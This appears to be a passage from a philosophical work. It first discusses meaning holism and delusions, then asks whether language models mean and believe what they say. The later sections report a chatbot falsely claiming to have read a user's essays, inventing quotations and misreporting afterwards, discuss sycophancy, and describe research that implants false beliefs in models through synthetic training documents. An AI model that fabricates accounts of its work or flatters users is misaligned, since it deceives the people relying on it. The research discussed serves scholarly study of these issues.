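A small example makes it easier to compare ways of deciding whether two people mean the same. From "*x* is dead", a doctor infers that

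1. *x*'s heart has stopped,
2. *x* can't speak,
3. *x* feels nothing,
4. *x* needs no food,
5. *x* will never live again.

Suppose a Cotard patient says "I am dead" and infers that she needs no food and will never live again. She refuses meals, but she agrees that her heart is beating and that she can talk and feel. An intensive care nurse accepts that dead people cannot talk or feel, need no food and will never live again. But she doesn't accept that their hearts must have stopped, because she has seen patients on ventilators whose hearts went on beating after their brains had died.

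| Way of comparing | Doctor and nurse | Doctor and patient |
|---|---|---|
| Strict identity of role | Different meanings | Different meanings |
| Core containing only inference 5 | Same meaning | Same meaning |
| Core containing inferences 3 and 5 | Same meaning | Different meanings |
| Graded similarity | 4 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

Strict identity treats the nurse and the patient alike, so it can't explain why only the patient's use of "dead" seems strange. A privileged core can separate them, but the verdict on the patient depends on which inferences we include in it. Graded similarity places the patient further from the doctor than the nurse is, but it doesn't set a threshold for when the difference is too great.

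The similarity score also depends on how we weight and count the inferences. If inference 5 matters six times as much as each of the others, the patient gets seven points out of ten, and her score rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Like JK, she may reason normally about everyone else. Suppose we count the five inferences separately for her and for 100 people she knows. That makes 505 inferences, and she differs from the doctor on three, so they agree on more than 99%.

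A deeper problem is that all these scores depend on the other words already matching. The doctor and the patient share inference 4 only if they both mean the same by "food". But from "she tasted her food", the doctor infers that the woman in front of him is alive, and the patient doesn't. By the role theorist's own standard, they differ in what they mean by "food", so they don't share inference 4. The same reasoning applies to "live" in inference 5, so there are no shared inferences left to count. Fodor and Lepore raised this objection to the appeal to similarity. Aydede (1993), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, argues that functional theories of internal content either are destructively holistic or can't specify when two people's thoughts have the same content.

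### A core of inferences

Christopher Peacocke's version of the privileged core works best for logical words. In his account, someone means "and" if she finds it compelling, without further argument, to infer *p* from "*p* and *q*" and to infer "*p* and *q*" from *p* together with *q*, whatever else she believes. Such a list of inferences is much harder to find for "dead", since the nurse fully understands the word but rejects the most obvious candidate. Critics raise the same objection to other proposed cores, arguing that a competent speaker can coherently doubt them.

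Elisabeth Pacherie argues in *Holophobia* that a thinker can have a core without the analytic-synthetic distinction Quine attacked, as long as the thinker treats some inferences as if they were true by definition. This is easier to defend, because it depends only on how the thinker reasons. But two people may treat different inferences this way. A patient who is certain that she is dead, and gives her heartbeat no weight as evidence, may have a core of her own. Pacherie's distinction could therefore keep what one person means from changing with every new belief, but it wouldn't ensure that two people mean the same thing.

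Lewis required only most of the inferences, so he didn't have to choose particular ones. With five inferences, any three would be enough, so the nurse's word "dead" would have the usual meaning and the patient's wouldn't, if we considered only what the patient says about herself. People who share most of the inferences can then still disagree. Block warns that this makes it more likely that several different meanings will satisfy the definition. Two speakers could also meet the requirement while sharing only one inference, since each might keep a different three of the five.

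### Similar contents

Gilbert Harman and Block proposed replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. A woman whose beliefs about cats differ slightly from her husband's would mean almost the same thing by "cat" as he does. Block compares this with degrees of belief. Someone who is 95% sure of each of 20 unrelated claims should be only about 36% sure that all of them are true. If we could describe her only as believing or disbelieving, she would seem to believe each claim but disbelieve that all of them are true, which looks like a contradiction. Block thinks degrees of similarity in meaning might remove the puzzles about disagreement in the same way. But he concedes that nobody has specified the dimensions along which meanings are similar.

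Even if we could measure similarity, it wouldn't always be high. Someone who grew up in Omaha and someone who has never been there may share few beliefs about the city, yet they can easily talk about it. Pessin (*In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, 1995) accepts that holism has such problems in principle but thinks it can avoid them in practice. That may well be true of words like "cat", but it is less reassuring for a deluded speaker, whose use of a word interests us because it is so unusual.

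Stich's theory is more specific than Block's. He compares beliefs by their causal patterns, the beliefs that surround them and what their words refer to, and he thinks the situation determines which of these matters most. Suppose two television producers want to keep a girl called Alice from winning the top prize in a quiz. One suggests asking her to complete Einstein's equation, and the other objects that she knows that E = mc². This objection seems natural, though Alice knows almost no physics. But if she had to use the equation to solve a problem, we would be inclined to deny that she believed it.

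On this account, Mrs T's state gradually became less like the belief other people express by saying "McKinley was assassinated", and there was no moment when she stopped believing it. The drawback is that whether someone has a particular belief depends partly on why we are asking. A nurse who wants to predict whether a Cotard patient will eat could say that the patient believes she is dead, while a colleague who wants to know whether the patient understands death could deny it, and neither would be wrong.

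### Causes and other speakers

Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge looked outside the speaker for what different people's words have in common. Stich illustrates the role of causes with Tom, an American, and Dick, a Victorian Englishman, who both say that Ike was a politician who played a lot of golf. They know the same few facts about "Ike" and would draw the same inferences. But Tom picked up the name from people talking about Dwight Eisenhower, and Dick from people talking about a fictional Victorian, Reginald Angell-James. Most people Stich asked said the two men had different beliefs.

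Other speakers can affect content in the same way. In Stich's simplified account, Americans use "chicory" for a curly salad leaf and the English use it for a smooth one. An American and an Englishman who know only that chicory is bitter are talking about different vegetables, because each uses the word as the people around him do.

If this is right, a Cotard patient who says "I am dead" is talking about death, as long as she is using the word she learned from everyone else. Her doctor contradicts her when he says she is alive, and she is wrong. This is an attractive result, but the same reasoning applies to Mrs T. She also learned "assassinated" from people who used it in the ordinary way, so her sentence still means that someone murdered McKinley. An externalist, who thinks meaning depends on things outside the speaker's head, can reply that a person can repeat a meaningful sentence without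 grasping it. But to explain what grasping it involves, he will probably have to mention some of the inferences Mrs T could no longer draw.

Appealing to a community raises other questions, such as whether the majority or the experts decide what a word means. If the experts decide, and all their inferences matter, the meanings of everyone's words will keep changing as the experts change their minds.

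Some philosophers combine the two approaches and say that meaning has two factors, reference and inferential role. Reference explains how people can disagree about the same thing, and inferential role explains how they think and act. We can also match the doctor's "food" with the patient's by what both words refer to, and then compare their roles. Fodor and Lepore ask what ensures that a word's role fits its reference. If the two are independent, a word could have the inferential role of "water" and refer to the number four.

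### No inferences at all

Fodor himself rejected step 1. His view, atomism, holds that each word or concept has its content independently of the others. On this view, "cat" is about cats because of a causal link with cats, whatever a person infers about them. Fodor therefore accepted that there could be a mind with only one belief.

Atomists can easily explain how people with different beliefs disagree about cats, but they have more trouble explaining mistakes. People sometimes say "cat" when a small dog runs past in the dark, so atomists have to explain why the word doesn't mean "cat or small dog". Fodor answered that dogs cause people to say "cat" only because cats do, and not the other way round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither this nor any similar proposal has convincingly solved the problem. It adds that causal theories fit words like "unless" and "quickly"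 poorly, because nobody applies these to things one at a time.

An atomist can treat the Cotard patient's "I am dead" as a mistake like the one about the dog, which leaves the meaning of "dead" unchanged. But the atomist must also accept that Mrs T could believe that McKinley was assassinated even when she had no idea what death was. This conflicts with what nearly everyone said about her, though Fodor could reply that people were judging how much she understood.

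### What Campbell's argument needs

John Campbell's argument that the husband no longer grasps the meaning of "wife" requires only a privileged core that includes checking whether the woman shares his memories. Strict holism would weaken the argument, because even learning his wife's shoe size would then change what the husband meant by "wife". Campbell's main difficulty is justifying why the memory check belongs in the core.

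Campbell's suggestion that delusions are framework propositions comes closer to holism, because every link the patient alters changes the meaning of "impostor". But the change is supposed to be local. *Delusions in the Two-Factor Theory* uses the Capgras delusion as its standard example of a delusion with a single theme, and the husband can use "wife" normally when he talks about other couples. If strict holism were true, a change in what he meant by "impostor" would spread to "wife", "house" and "dinner" in everything he said. Campbell therefore can't combine strict holism with a change of meaning confined to one subject.

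He can hold both that the change in meaning is local and that meanings can be more or less similar. The difference between the husband's meaning and his doctor's might be large when they discuss this woman and too small to matter when they discuss dinner. Bayne and Pacherie, in *Experience, belief, and the interpretive fold*, ask whether delusional utterances are meaningful or mere noises. If meaning comes in degrees, some of these utterances might be partly meaningful.

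Akeel Bilgrami's version of holism also allows meanings to vary with the situation. He distinguishes what a word means given all of a person's beliefs from what it means in a particular conversation, where only a few of those beliefs matter. Two people with very different beliefs about sugar can mean the same by "sugar" when one offers it to the other with coffee, because only their beliefs about its taste and appearance matter there. Similarly, the husband and his doctor might mean the same by "wife" when they discuss the doctor's marriage but not when they discuss the husband's.

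However, this creates a problem when people disagree, because the belief they disagree about is relevant to their conversation. Bilgrami's solution is to include in the local meaning only what both people accept. In the doctor's office, that would exclude the claim that the woman is the husband's wife. The two men could then mean the same thing by "wife" while disagreeing about whether she is his wife.

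JK's remarks also count against a local change of meaning. She treated herself as an exception, which makes sense only if she meant the same thing by "dead" when she talked about herself as when she talked about other people. Someone who uses "bank" for both a lender and the side of a river doesn't think of one as an exception to the rules for the other.

### Evidence for a belief and the content of a belief

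An interpreter often has to know a great deal about a person to work out what one of his sentences means, but it doesn't follow that everything she relies on helps to give the sentence its meaning. Similarly, a detective may have to decide whether the cook is honest before she can tell whether the butler was in the pantry, even though where the butler was doesn't depend on the cook's honesty.

This weaker claim, that the evidence for one attribution depends on other attributions, doesn't have the strange consequences of holism about content. A doctor can use a Cotard patient's remarks about food, funerals and her heartbeat to decide what she means by "dead", and still conclude that she means the same thing by it as he does. He might reach the same conclusion about another patient from quite different remarks.

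Interpretationists can't separate the two claims so easily, because they think a person's beliefs depend on the best interpretation of everything she does. But they don't have to accept that every difference in belief changes the meaning of every word. The best interpretation of the patient's "dead" might be the same whether she rejects two or three of the five inferences about herself, just as an election can have the same winner after a few people change their votes.

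## Applying radical interpretation to a language model

Some steps of radical interpretation are much easier with a language model than with the Capgras husband. The interpreter can skip Quine's tests for "yes" and "no", because the model's output is in English. She can also go back to an earlier point in a conversation and ask something else, which nobody can do with the husband. But she can't assume that the sentences mean what they seem to mean, that anything believes them, or that they all come from one speaker.

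### Whether the words mean anything

When Anthropic's assistant Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", most people give the sentence the meaning it would have if a person had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that this is a kind of pretence. In their example, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". What she said seems false, which suggests that her intention determines which meaning of "bat" she used. They extend the point to all words, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages.

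The intention needn't be conscious, as long as Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even unconscious intentions of this kind. A model's software turns each token into a list of numbers, and "bat" gets the same list in both senses. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so if a model had beliefs, they would be about which tokens tend to follow which. On this view, its output is like an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell a sentence. Readers pretend that a competent speaker produced it, and the pretence often leads them to true beliefs.

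The claim about "bat" holds only for the first stage of processing. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that the network then adjusts the numbers for each word based on the words before it, so "bat" gets different numbers after "cave" than after "cricket". They also reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. For example, a system continuing a physics textbook would do better with some grasp of physics.

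Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, accept that chatbots probably lack the right intentions but deny that words need them to be meaningful. In their example, a doctor wants Mary to have her medicine at six. He thinks it is four because his watch has stopped, but it is five. He points at Room 9, where he thinks Mary is, and tells the nurse that the patient should have the medicine in two hours. Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, so Jane gets the medicine at seven. The nurse can fairly say that she followed his instructions, so his words had a meaning he didn't intend. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the doctor at least intended to speak English, so the case doesn't show that words can have meaning without any intentions behind them.

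The meaning of a model's output might instead come from the people who wrote its training text. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that a photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if someone copied it by accident. Models mostly produce new sentences, but so would a simple program that swapped names in sentences from a book. If it turned "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result would be new and false but still meaningful, because the program kept the structure of the original. Models seem to preserve something similar, since a model trained on gibberish would almost certainly produce gibberish.

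Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if "intelligible" means only that a reader can make sense of the words, the ant's trail is intelligible too. But unlike the shape of the trail, a model's output depends on how people use English, so it is reasonable for the interpreter to read the output as English.

The interpreter still has to find out whether the model believes what it says. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone with plenty of beliefs can pronounce French sentences without knowing any French. The usual signs of belief are also weaker for a model, since its sentences may be mostly right just because the people who wrote its training text believed what they wrote and were mostly right.

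### What conversation alone can't show

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and tries to tell which is which. In his essay "Turing's Test", Davidson said he thought typed answers couldn't show whether a machine meant anything by its words, because the questioner couldn't see how those words were connected to the world. She would need to watch the machine respond to things she could observe too.

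A model that receives only text will output "It's raining" when earlier text mentions rain, whatever the weather. Davidson holds that basic beliefs are about what causes them, so any beliefs such a model had might be about text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest something very similar, that they would be about tokens.

But texts have causes too, and people often write about rain because it is raining. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel in fact proved. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim she is still talking about him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can refer to Peano in the same way, by picking up his name from people who used it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires intending to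 use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor.

Even if models can borrow names, borrowing would not give them everything Lucy has, because she can see and touch many of the things she talks about. If all her words were borrowed, an interpreter would have no independent way to check what any of them meant to her.

Many current systems have some contact with an environment. Goldstein and Levinstein mention models that process pictures as well as text, and a robot arm that can pick out a bag of crisps from a counter with the help of a language model. Coding agents are perhaps the best case for an interpreter. An agent runs a test on some software, outputs "The test failed", changes a line of code and runs the test again. The interpreter can see the result herself and can make the test pass or fail. If the agent outputs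 the sentence only when the test has failed, and then looks for the fault, the interpreter has the kind of evidence Davidson wanted.

At first, the interpreter has evidence about only a few sentences, though she can extend it to others that share their words. Contact with the world is also not enough for belief, since even a smoke alarm has that. The agent is a better candidate for belief than the alarm because "The test failed" leads it to act differently depending on which test failed and what else it has found.

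### Answers that follow the questioner

Stone and Stojnić describe a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She supplied links, and ChatGPT praised the essays and claimed to be reading "every word". It hadn't opened any of them, and it quoted lines she had never written. When she objected, it admitted that it hadn't been able to read one essay but falsely implied that it had read others.

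A person who did this would be lying, because he would know that he hadn't read the essays. To say the same of ChatGPT, an interpreter would need evidence that it had detected that the text was missing before Guinzburg complained. Otherwise, her complaint may just have made an apology the most likely continuation. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. They trace it partly to training that rewards answers people rate highly, since people often prefer answers that agree with them.

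Sycophancy interferes with the first step of radical interpretation, finding the sentences a speaker holds true. When a sycophantic model changes from dissent to assent, the cause may be the questioner's opinion. Quine could set aside as a rare case the man who thought the linguist wanted something to shoot, but sycophancy is common in chatbots.

A chatbot's tendency to agree with users may also affect only part of an answer. Stone and Stojnić imagine a chatbot whose training favours the word "yes". A user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that she thinks it's P. The chatbot outputs "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, so it opens by agreeing with her either way but still gives the correct answer.

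An interpreter should ask the same question neutrally, then with a hint in each direction, and read the whole answer each time. If the model asserts "Q" in every case, she has some reason to attribute a belief in it. If the answer always follows the hint, she learns only what the questioner thinks.

### The network, the conversation or the character

Comparing answers in this way assumes that they come from the same speaker. The husband is clearly one speaker, but one trained network can produce thousands of conversations at once, and in most of them it writes the lines of an assistant with a name and a fairly constant manner. The interpreter could treat the network, a single conversation or the assistant as the believer.

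Suppose one network produces four statements about the same bridge:

1. Ana asks about her five-tonne van, and the assistant tells her that the bridge will carry it.
2. Twenty messages later, with no new information, the assistant tells Ana that her van is too heavy for the bridge.
3. In another conversation, the assistant tells Ben that a five-tonne van is too heavy for the bridge.
4. Cleo asks for a story, and a boastful ferryman in it declares that no five-tonne van could cross the bridge.

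If we treat each statement as an assertion by its speaker, then which pairs of statements are inconsistent depends on who we take the speaker to be.

| Statements | The network | One conversation | The assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| 1 and 3 | Inconsistent | Different speakers | Inconsistent |
| 1 and 4 | Inconsistent | Different speakers | Different speakers |

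The network appears the least consistent partly because the table treats the ferryman's line as an assertion. A novelist doesn't contradict herself when her characters disagree. We could go further and treat all the network's output as prediction. Then, even if its sentences to Ana and Ben conflict, its predictions about how the two conversations continue don't, because they are about different conversations.

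This is also a reason not to treat the probability of a word as a degree of belief. Suppose the network gives the word "safe" a probability of 0.7 after "The bridge is". That figure depends on who seems to be speaking and how such people usually talk, so it doesn't show that the network is 70% confident that the bridge is safe. In the ferryman's speech, the same word might have a probability close to zero.

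Goldstein and Levinstein suggest treating each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent that plays chess with one user wants to win and has no interest in the poem another user requested. On this view, the conflicting answers Ana and Ben received came from different agents. But what an agent believes also depends on what it would have said in other circumstances. If writing "lorry" instead of "van" would have gotten Ana the opposite answer, the agent in her conversation has no stable belief about the bridge, even though nobody saw that answer. The interpreter can test this by rerunning the conversation with the word changed.

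Treating the assistant as the believer fits the way most users talk, and it lets the interpreter set the ferryman aside. But she then has to decide which lines belong to the assistant. If she left out every line that didn't fit the rest, the assistant would be perfectly consistent by definition. She needs an independent test for excluding a line, such as whether a user had asked for a story.

Language agents add another candidate because they have a store of sentences called a memory stream. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) proposes that such an agent's belief that P is best identified with a sentence in the store whose content is P. This gives the believer some continuity from one day to the next. But to count as a belief, a stored sentence would have to guide what the agent does. If the store contained "the bridge is unsafe" while the agent kept sending vans across, the interpreter would face the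 same conflict between words and conduct.

### Role-play

Perhaps the assistant is a character, like the ferryman. Training on human writing enables a network to continue speeches by liars, children and fictional robots, and further training makes a helpful assistant its usual speaker. On this view, the assistant's sentences mean what they seem to mean but don't express beliefs, and when the assistant contradicts itself, the network has failed to keep the character consistent.

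A human performer has beliefs of her own. An actress playing Lady Macbeth knows there is no blood on her hands. If the network also has beliefs of its own, the interpreter's task is now to find out the performer's beliefs instead of the character's. If it has none, nobody is pretending, and calling the output role-play means only that it resembles what a certain kind of person would write.

The interpreter can compare what the assistant does inside a performance with what it does outside it. Suppose that after the ferryman's story, Cleo asks for a real route for her five-tonne van, and the assistant sends her over the bridge. That is good evidence that the ferryman's warning was only part of the story. To show that the assistant's own statements are also role-play, she would need to find a similar setting in which something else guided its output. If she never finds one, she will expect the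 same behaviour whether the assistant believes the bridge is safe or is only playing someone who believes it.

This is especially awkward when the system acts as an agent, because an agent playing a programmer really changes the files, unlike an actor playing a poisoner, who doesn't kill anyone. Gregory Currie faced the same difficulty with the patient who shot at his second head.

### New names

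Lederman and Mahowald think that a model's use of new names may be evidence that it has beliefs and intentions. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a name for them and give facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But anybody in the training text is very unlikely to have used it for him, so the model probably didn't copy the reference from there.

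If the name does refer to him, something must connect the two. Lederman and Mahowald consider four sources of human intention and find problems with each:

- People who rate a model's answers help to shape it, but a model without that training could probably do the task too.
- The developers may intend the model's words to have meanings, much as the maker of a thermometer intends its numbers to stand for temperatures. But a team might build the same network only to measure how probable sentences are, and its output would seem no less meaningful.
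- The user may intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description, but the same prompt could reach the model by chance, with no user behind it.
- A reader may connect the name with Robespierre, but a reader could equally find a meaning in marks that the wind made in sand.

It would be simpler to say that the model intended the name for Robespierre. For an interpretationist, the success of this explanation is evidence that the model has intentions, along with beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should therefore become more confident that models have such states, though they don't claim to have shown that interpretationism is true.

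If we explain the model's words by an intention, we should also say when that intention began. A person who invents a name for Robespierre has him in mind before describing him, but the model might have produced "Marion Starlight" first and settled on a particular person only as it added details. Most of those details also fit Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day.

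The interpreter could go back to the point just after the name first appeared and let the model continue 100 times. If it described Robespierre nearly every time, the name was probably connected with him from the start. If it described Robespierre in some continuations and Marie Antoinette in others, there would have been no fact yet about whom the name referred to. Many newer models write out some reasoning before they answer. If the model had written there that the name referred to Robespierre, the interpreter would have a record of the choice, though she would still have to check that the answer depended on it.

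### Inner representations and steady action

Lederman and Mahowald rely on how well attitudes explain behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein ask both whether models represent the world internally and whether they are disposed to act as steadily as beliefs and desires require.

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have inner representations. Different theories require an inner representation to carry information about the world, affect behaviour, enter into sensible reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. They argue that models meet all five conditions. For example, one network was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%.

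They leave the question about action open. Some evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had already played the role of accepting or refusing them. Coding agents provide better evidence, because they divide a large task into steps, test the results and try something else when a plan fails. A natural explanation of this behavior appeals to what the agent believes about the software and what it is trying to achieve.

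Goldstein and Levinstein note that an AI agent's goals come from its user, and that agents often begin each session with no memory of the last. Neither complication seems decisive. An employee can want to finish a report because her manager asked for it, and a patient who forgets each day's events still has beliefs during the day. Their other worry, which they take from Raphaël Millière, is more serious. An agent's training, its developers' standing instructions and its user's request may conflict, with no overall order of priority among them. If so, no single set of desires explains what the agent does, and an interpreter needs such a set to infer the agent's beliefs from its actions.

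They regard instability as potentially the greatest threat, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change the output. They suggest treating each conversation as a separate agent. They also suggest that a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing its user, in which case different answers would be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs.

This could be true, but it could also excuse any inconsistency. The interpreter needs a case in which the agent acts on the supposed belief despite the flattery. Suppose a user insists that faulty code is correct, and the agent agrees but repairs the fault anyway. The repair would suggest that it had registered the fault all along. If it agreed and left the fault alone, the interpreter would have no reason to think that it believed anything different from what it said.

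Instability also matters to philosophers who identify beliefs with inner representations. Most of them think a belief must guide behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a representation that guides behaviour only under some prompts is a belief. For example, a network might represent the position of every piece on a board but fail to use this information when a user asks who is winning.

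### Whether a chatbot is rational enough

The rationality constraint suggests a shorter argument against attributing thoughts to a chatbot. Anything that thinks must respond at least roughly correctly to its evidence. A chatbot that invents quotations from an essay it hasn't opened, or gives up a right answer because a user disapproves, doesn't do this, so it doesn't think.

People often reason badly too, so the first premise can require only some good reasoning. A few bad answers don't prove that a chatbot fails to meet it. A coding agent that finds the cause of a failed test is responding correctly to evidence, even if the same network makes up quotations in another conversation.

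A defender of the argument could reply that a Capgras patient's mistakes are confined to one subject, while a chatbot can fail on any subject if the wording is unlucky. This is a fair objection to treating the network as one thinker. It is a weaker objection to treating a single conversation that way if the conversation has gone well and would have gone well under other wordings too. Its strength in that case depends on how often small changes in wording make the answers fail, which differs between systems and can change with each new model.

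Goldstein and Levinstein also answer an objection based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a believer must be able to change her mind in response to strong evidence. The objection is that a network cannot learn from a user because its parameters normally stay fixed after training. They reply that its answers can still change within a conversation when it receives new information. If Ana gives the weight of her van and the answer changes because of it, the conversation meets Helton's condition, although the unchanging network may not.

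### Taking everyday descriptions at face value

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025), as Goldstein and Levinstein report it, argues that chatbots have beliefs and desires because they plainly answer questions and make suggestions. On this view, we don't need to choose a theory of belief first, just as we don't need one to say that a neighbour believes it will rain.

The argument depends on what "answers" means. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people converse for reasons. We ask a question because we want to know something and believe that the other person may be able to tell us. If answering means taking part in this kind of exchange, a system that answers questions has beliefs and desires, but anyone who doubts that chatbots have them will also doubt that they answer questions in this sense. In a weaker sense, a timetable answers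 the question of when the next train leaves, though nobody thinks it wants to help. Stone and Stojnić mention similar phrases, such as "the search found", which we use without implying that a search engine knows anything.

Cappelen and Dever could reply that a chatbot does far more than a timetable. It can explain an answer, correct it and apply it to a new case, and the everyday description helps us predict this behavior. The reply is good where the predictions succeed, but it makes the argument depend on how the system behaves after it answers, which the everyday description was supposed to let us ignore.

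The survey about Don, the man with the brain injury, gives another reason for caution. Most respondents let his words outweigh his conduct. If people do the same with chatbots, they will attribute beliefs as soon as they read a fluent answer, before they have seen whether anything else the system does fits it.

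## Experiments on models whose words and conduct differ

Since 2025, experiments have tested whether a language model's behaviour fits its words, using definitions, implanted facts, stated values and written explanations. When the two don't match, the model might have an ordinary belief that it fails to act on, mean something unusual by its words, be reciting or supposing, or have no definite belief. Most of these experiments used models that are now old, so they are better evidence about how to tell these possibilities apart than about what current systems do.

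### Defining a concept and using it

In the experiment that produced GPT-4o's unrhymed ABAB verse, Mancoridis and colleagues measured failure by what they call the potemkin rate. This is the share of tasks that a model gets wrong when they require it to use a concept it has defined correctly. When guessing would give the right answer half the time, they doubled the share, so that a model that guessed would score 1:

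potemkin rate = 2 × (wrong answers / all answers).

The published rates are hard to compare because the researchers doubled the rate for judging examples, to 0.55, but not the rate for writing or editing them, which was 0.40. Before doubling, the rate for judging examples was about 0.28, so the models made fewer mistakes in judging examples than in producing them.

The researchers didn't give people the same tasks. They use examples to argue that nobody who understood the concepts would make such mistakes, but students often memorise definitions they can't apply. To partly address this, they also tried a stricter entry test, which required a model to judge several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further examples.

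Some of the failures may have little to do with the concept. A model asked to write an example of strict dominance, in which one option in a game is better than another whatever the other players do, also had to follow instructions on details such as the number of players. In the psychology tasks, experts judged whether posts from an online forum showed particular biases, and reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgments.

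The researchers also checked whether the models agreed with themselves. Each model wrote either an example of a concept or something that was deliberately not an example, and then had to judge in a separate query whether it was one. These are the results for four of the models, with the doubling removed:

| Model | Misjudged prepared examples | Failed to write a correct example | Contradicted itself about its own example |
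|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 2% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves in nearly a third of cases, so no single rule, right or wrong, explains both the examples they wrote and how they judged those examples. This counts against the idea that they meant something unusual by the words. DeepSeek-R1 failed to write a correct example about as often as GPT-4o did, but it almost never contradicted itself. It may have only recited the correct definition while consistently following a mistaken rule, or its examples may have fitted the concept but broken the extra instructions. We can't tell which from the overall figures.

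By Campbell's test, someone who grasps a term has knowledge that controls how she uses it. The models' definitions didn't reliably control their use of the concepts, but they judged nearly three in four examples correctly, so they were far from the stranger who used "alpha" without any pattern. Some literary terms were also harder for them because they process tokens, not sounds. A person deaf from birth might likewise define rhyme correctly and still choose words that don't rhyme. But this doesn't explain why the models also failed in game theory.

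In a further test, the models wrote new questions, answered them and marked the answers, and 31% of the marks differed from those a model that understood the concept would have given. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on misunderstanding, because a model that marks a right answer wrong has misunderstood something too. But in one of their examples, a model correctly answers that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejects the answer. People also lose count of generations, and we don't usually conclude from this that they don't know what a cousin is.

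### Facts implanted by training

A model's training text may contain a correct definition thousands of times, so it is hard to tell whether the model believes the definition or is only repeating it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by implanting 24 false claims of their own choosing, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some concerned news too recent to appear in its training text. Another was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. One of the most extreme was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter.

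The researchers compared several ways of implanting a claim in a model. They asserted it in persuasive standing instructions, altered particular parameters, or trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents described a whole world in which the claim was true, because changing one fact can change many others. If gravity weakened faster with distance, for example, the earth's year might have a different length.

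A model that believed the claim about cakes should use it even when nobody mentions it. The researchers therefore had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, with the unaltered Llama as a baseline. The instructions and the document training both led the model to apply most of the claims in these tasks, though they were less successful with the most extreme ones. Altering particular parameters mostly failed to do this.

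Instructions and document training produced different results once the researchers challenged the model. They told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer according to what it actually believed. They also asked it to find the mistake in a text that asserted the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. When the claim came only from an instruction, the model often abandoned it. After document training, it kept all but the least plausible claims and often tried to convince its opponent.

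Slocum and colleagues count resistance to challenge as a sign of deep belief. Resistance is an imperfect sign, because beliefs ought to respond to evidence, and a belief that no argument can shift looks more like a delusion. A model trained on 40,000 documents supporting a claim also has more reason to keep it than a model given a single instruction. The most useful challenge is therefore the request for the model to say what it actually believed, which contained a general warning but no evidence about cakes or gravity. A speaker who drops a claim when asked this was probably only supposing it, and the instructed model dropped its claims much of the time. The document-trained model's answers changed only slightly, which suggests that it held the claims as ordinary beliefs.

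The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning, and varied how long it reasoned before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens. Longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the claims' effect on its answers. In one answer, the model noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

The inverse cube law gave the strangest result. The trained model used the law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked what was wrong with a text that asserted it, the model correctly said the law was false. The request implies that the text contains a mistake, so the model may partly have been going along with that implication. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same request usually didn't make it reject more plausible claims.

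The case resembles that of the Capgras patient who said he would find his own story hard to believe if someone else told it. An interpreter could say, with Davidson, that the model has two conflicting beliefs and that different questions bring out different ones. She could also say, with Schwitzgebel, that it is somewhere in between believing the law and not believing it. The published rates don't help her choose, because the researchers discarded answers that didn't clearly fit either the false claim or the truth. Those answers might have shown how often the model was in between.

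This experiment used no models from 2026. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence that document training works better on larger models, but they left open whether it would work on much more capable ones.

### Stated values and choices

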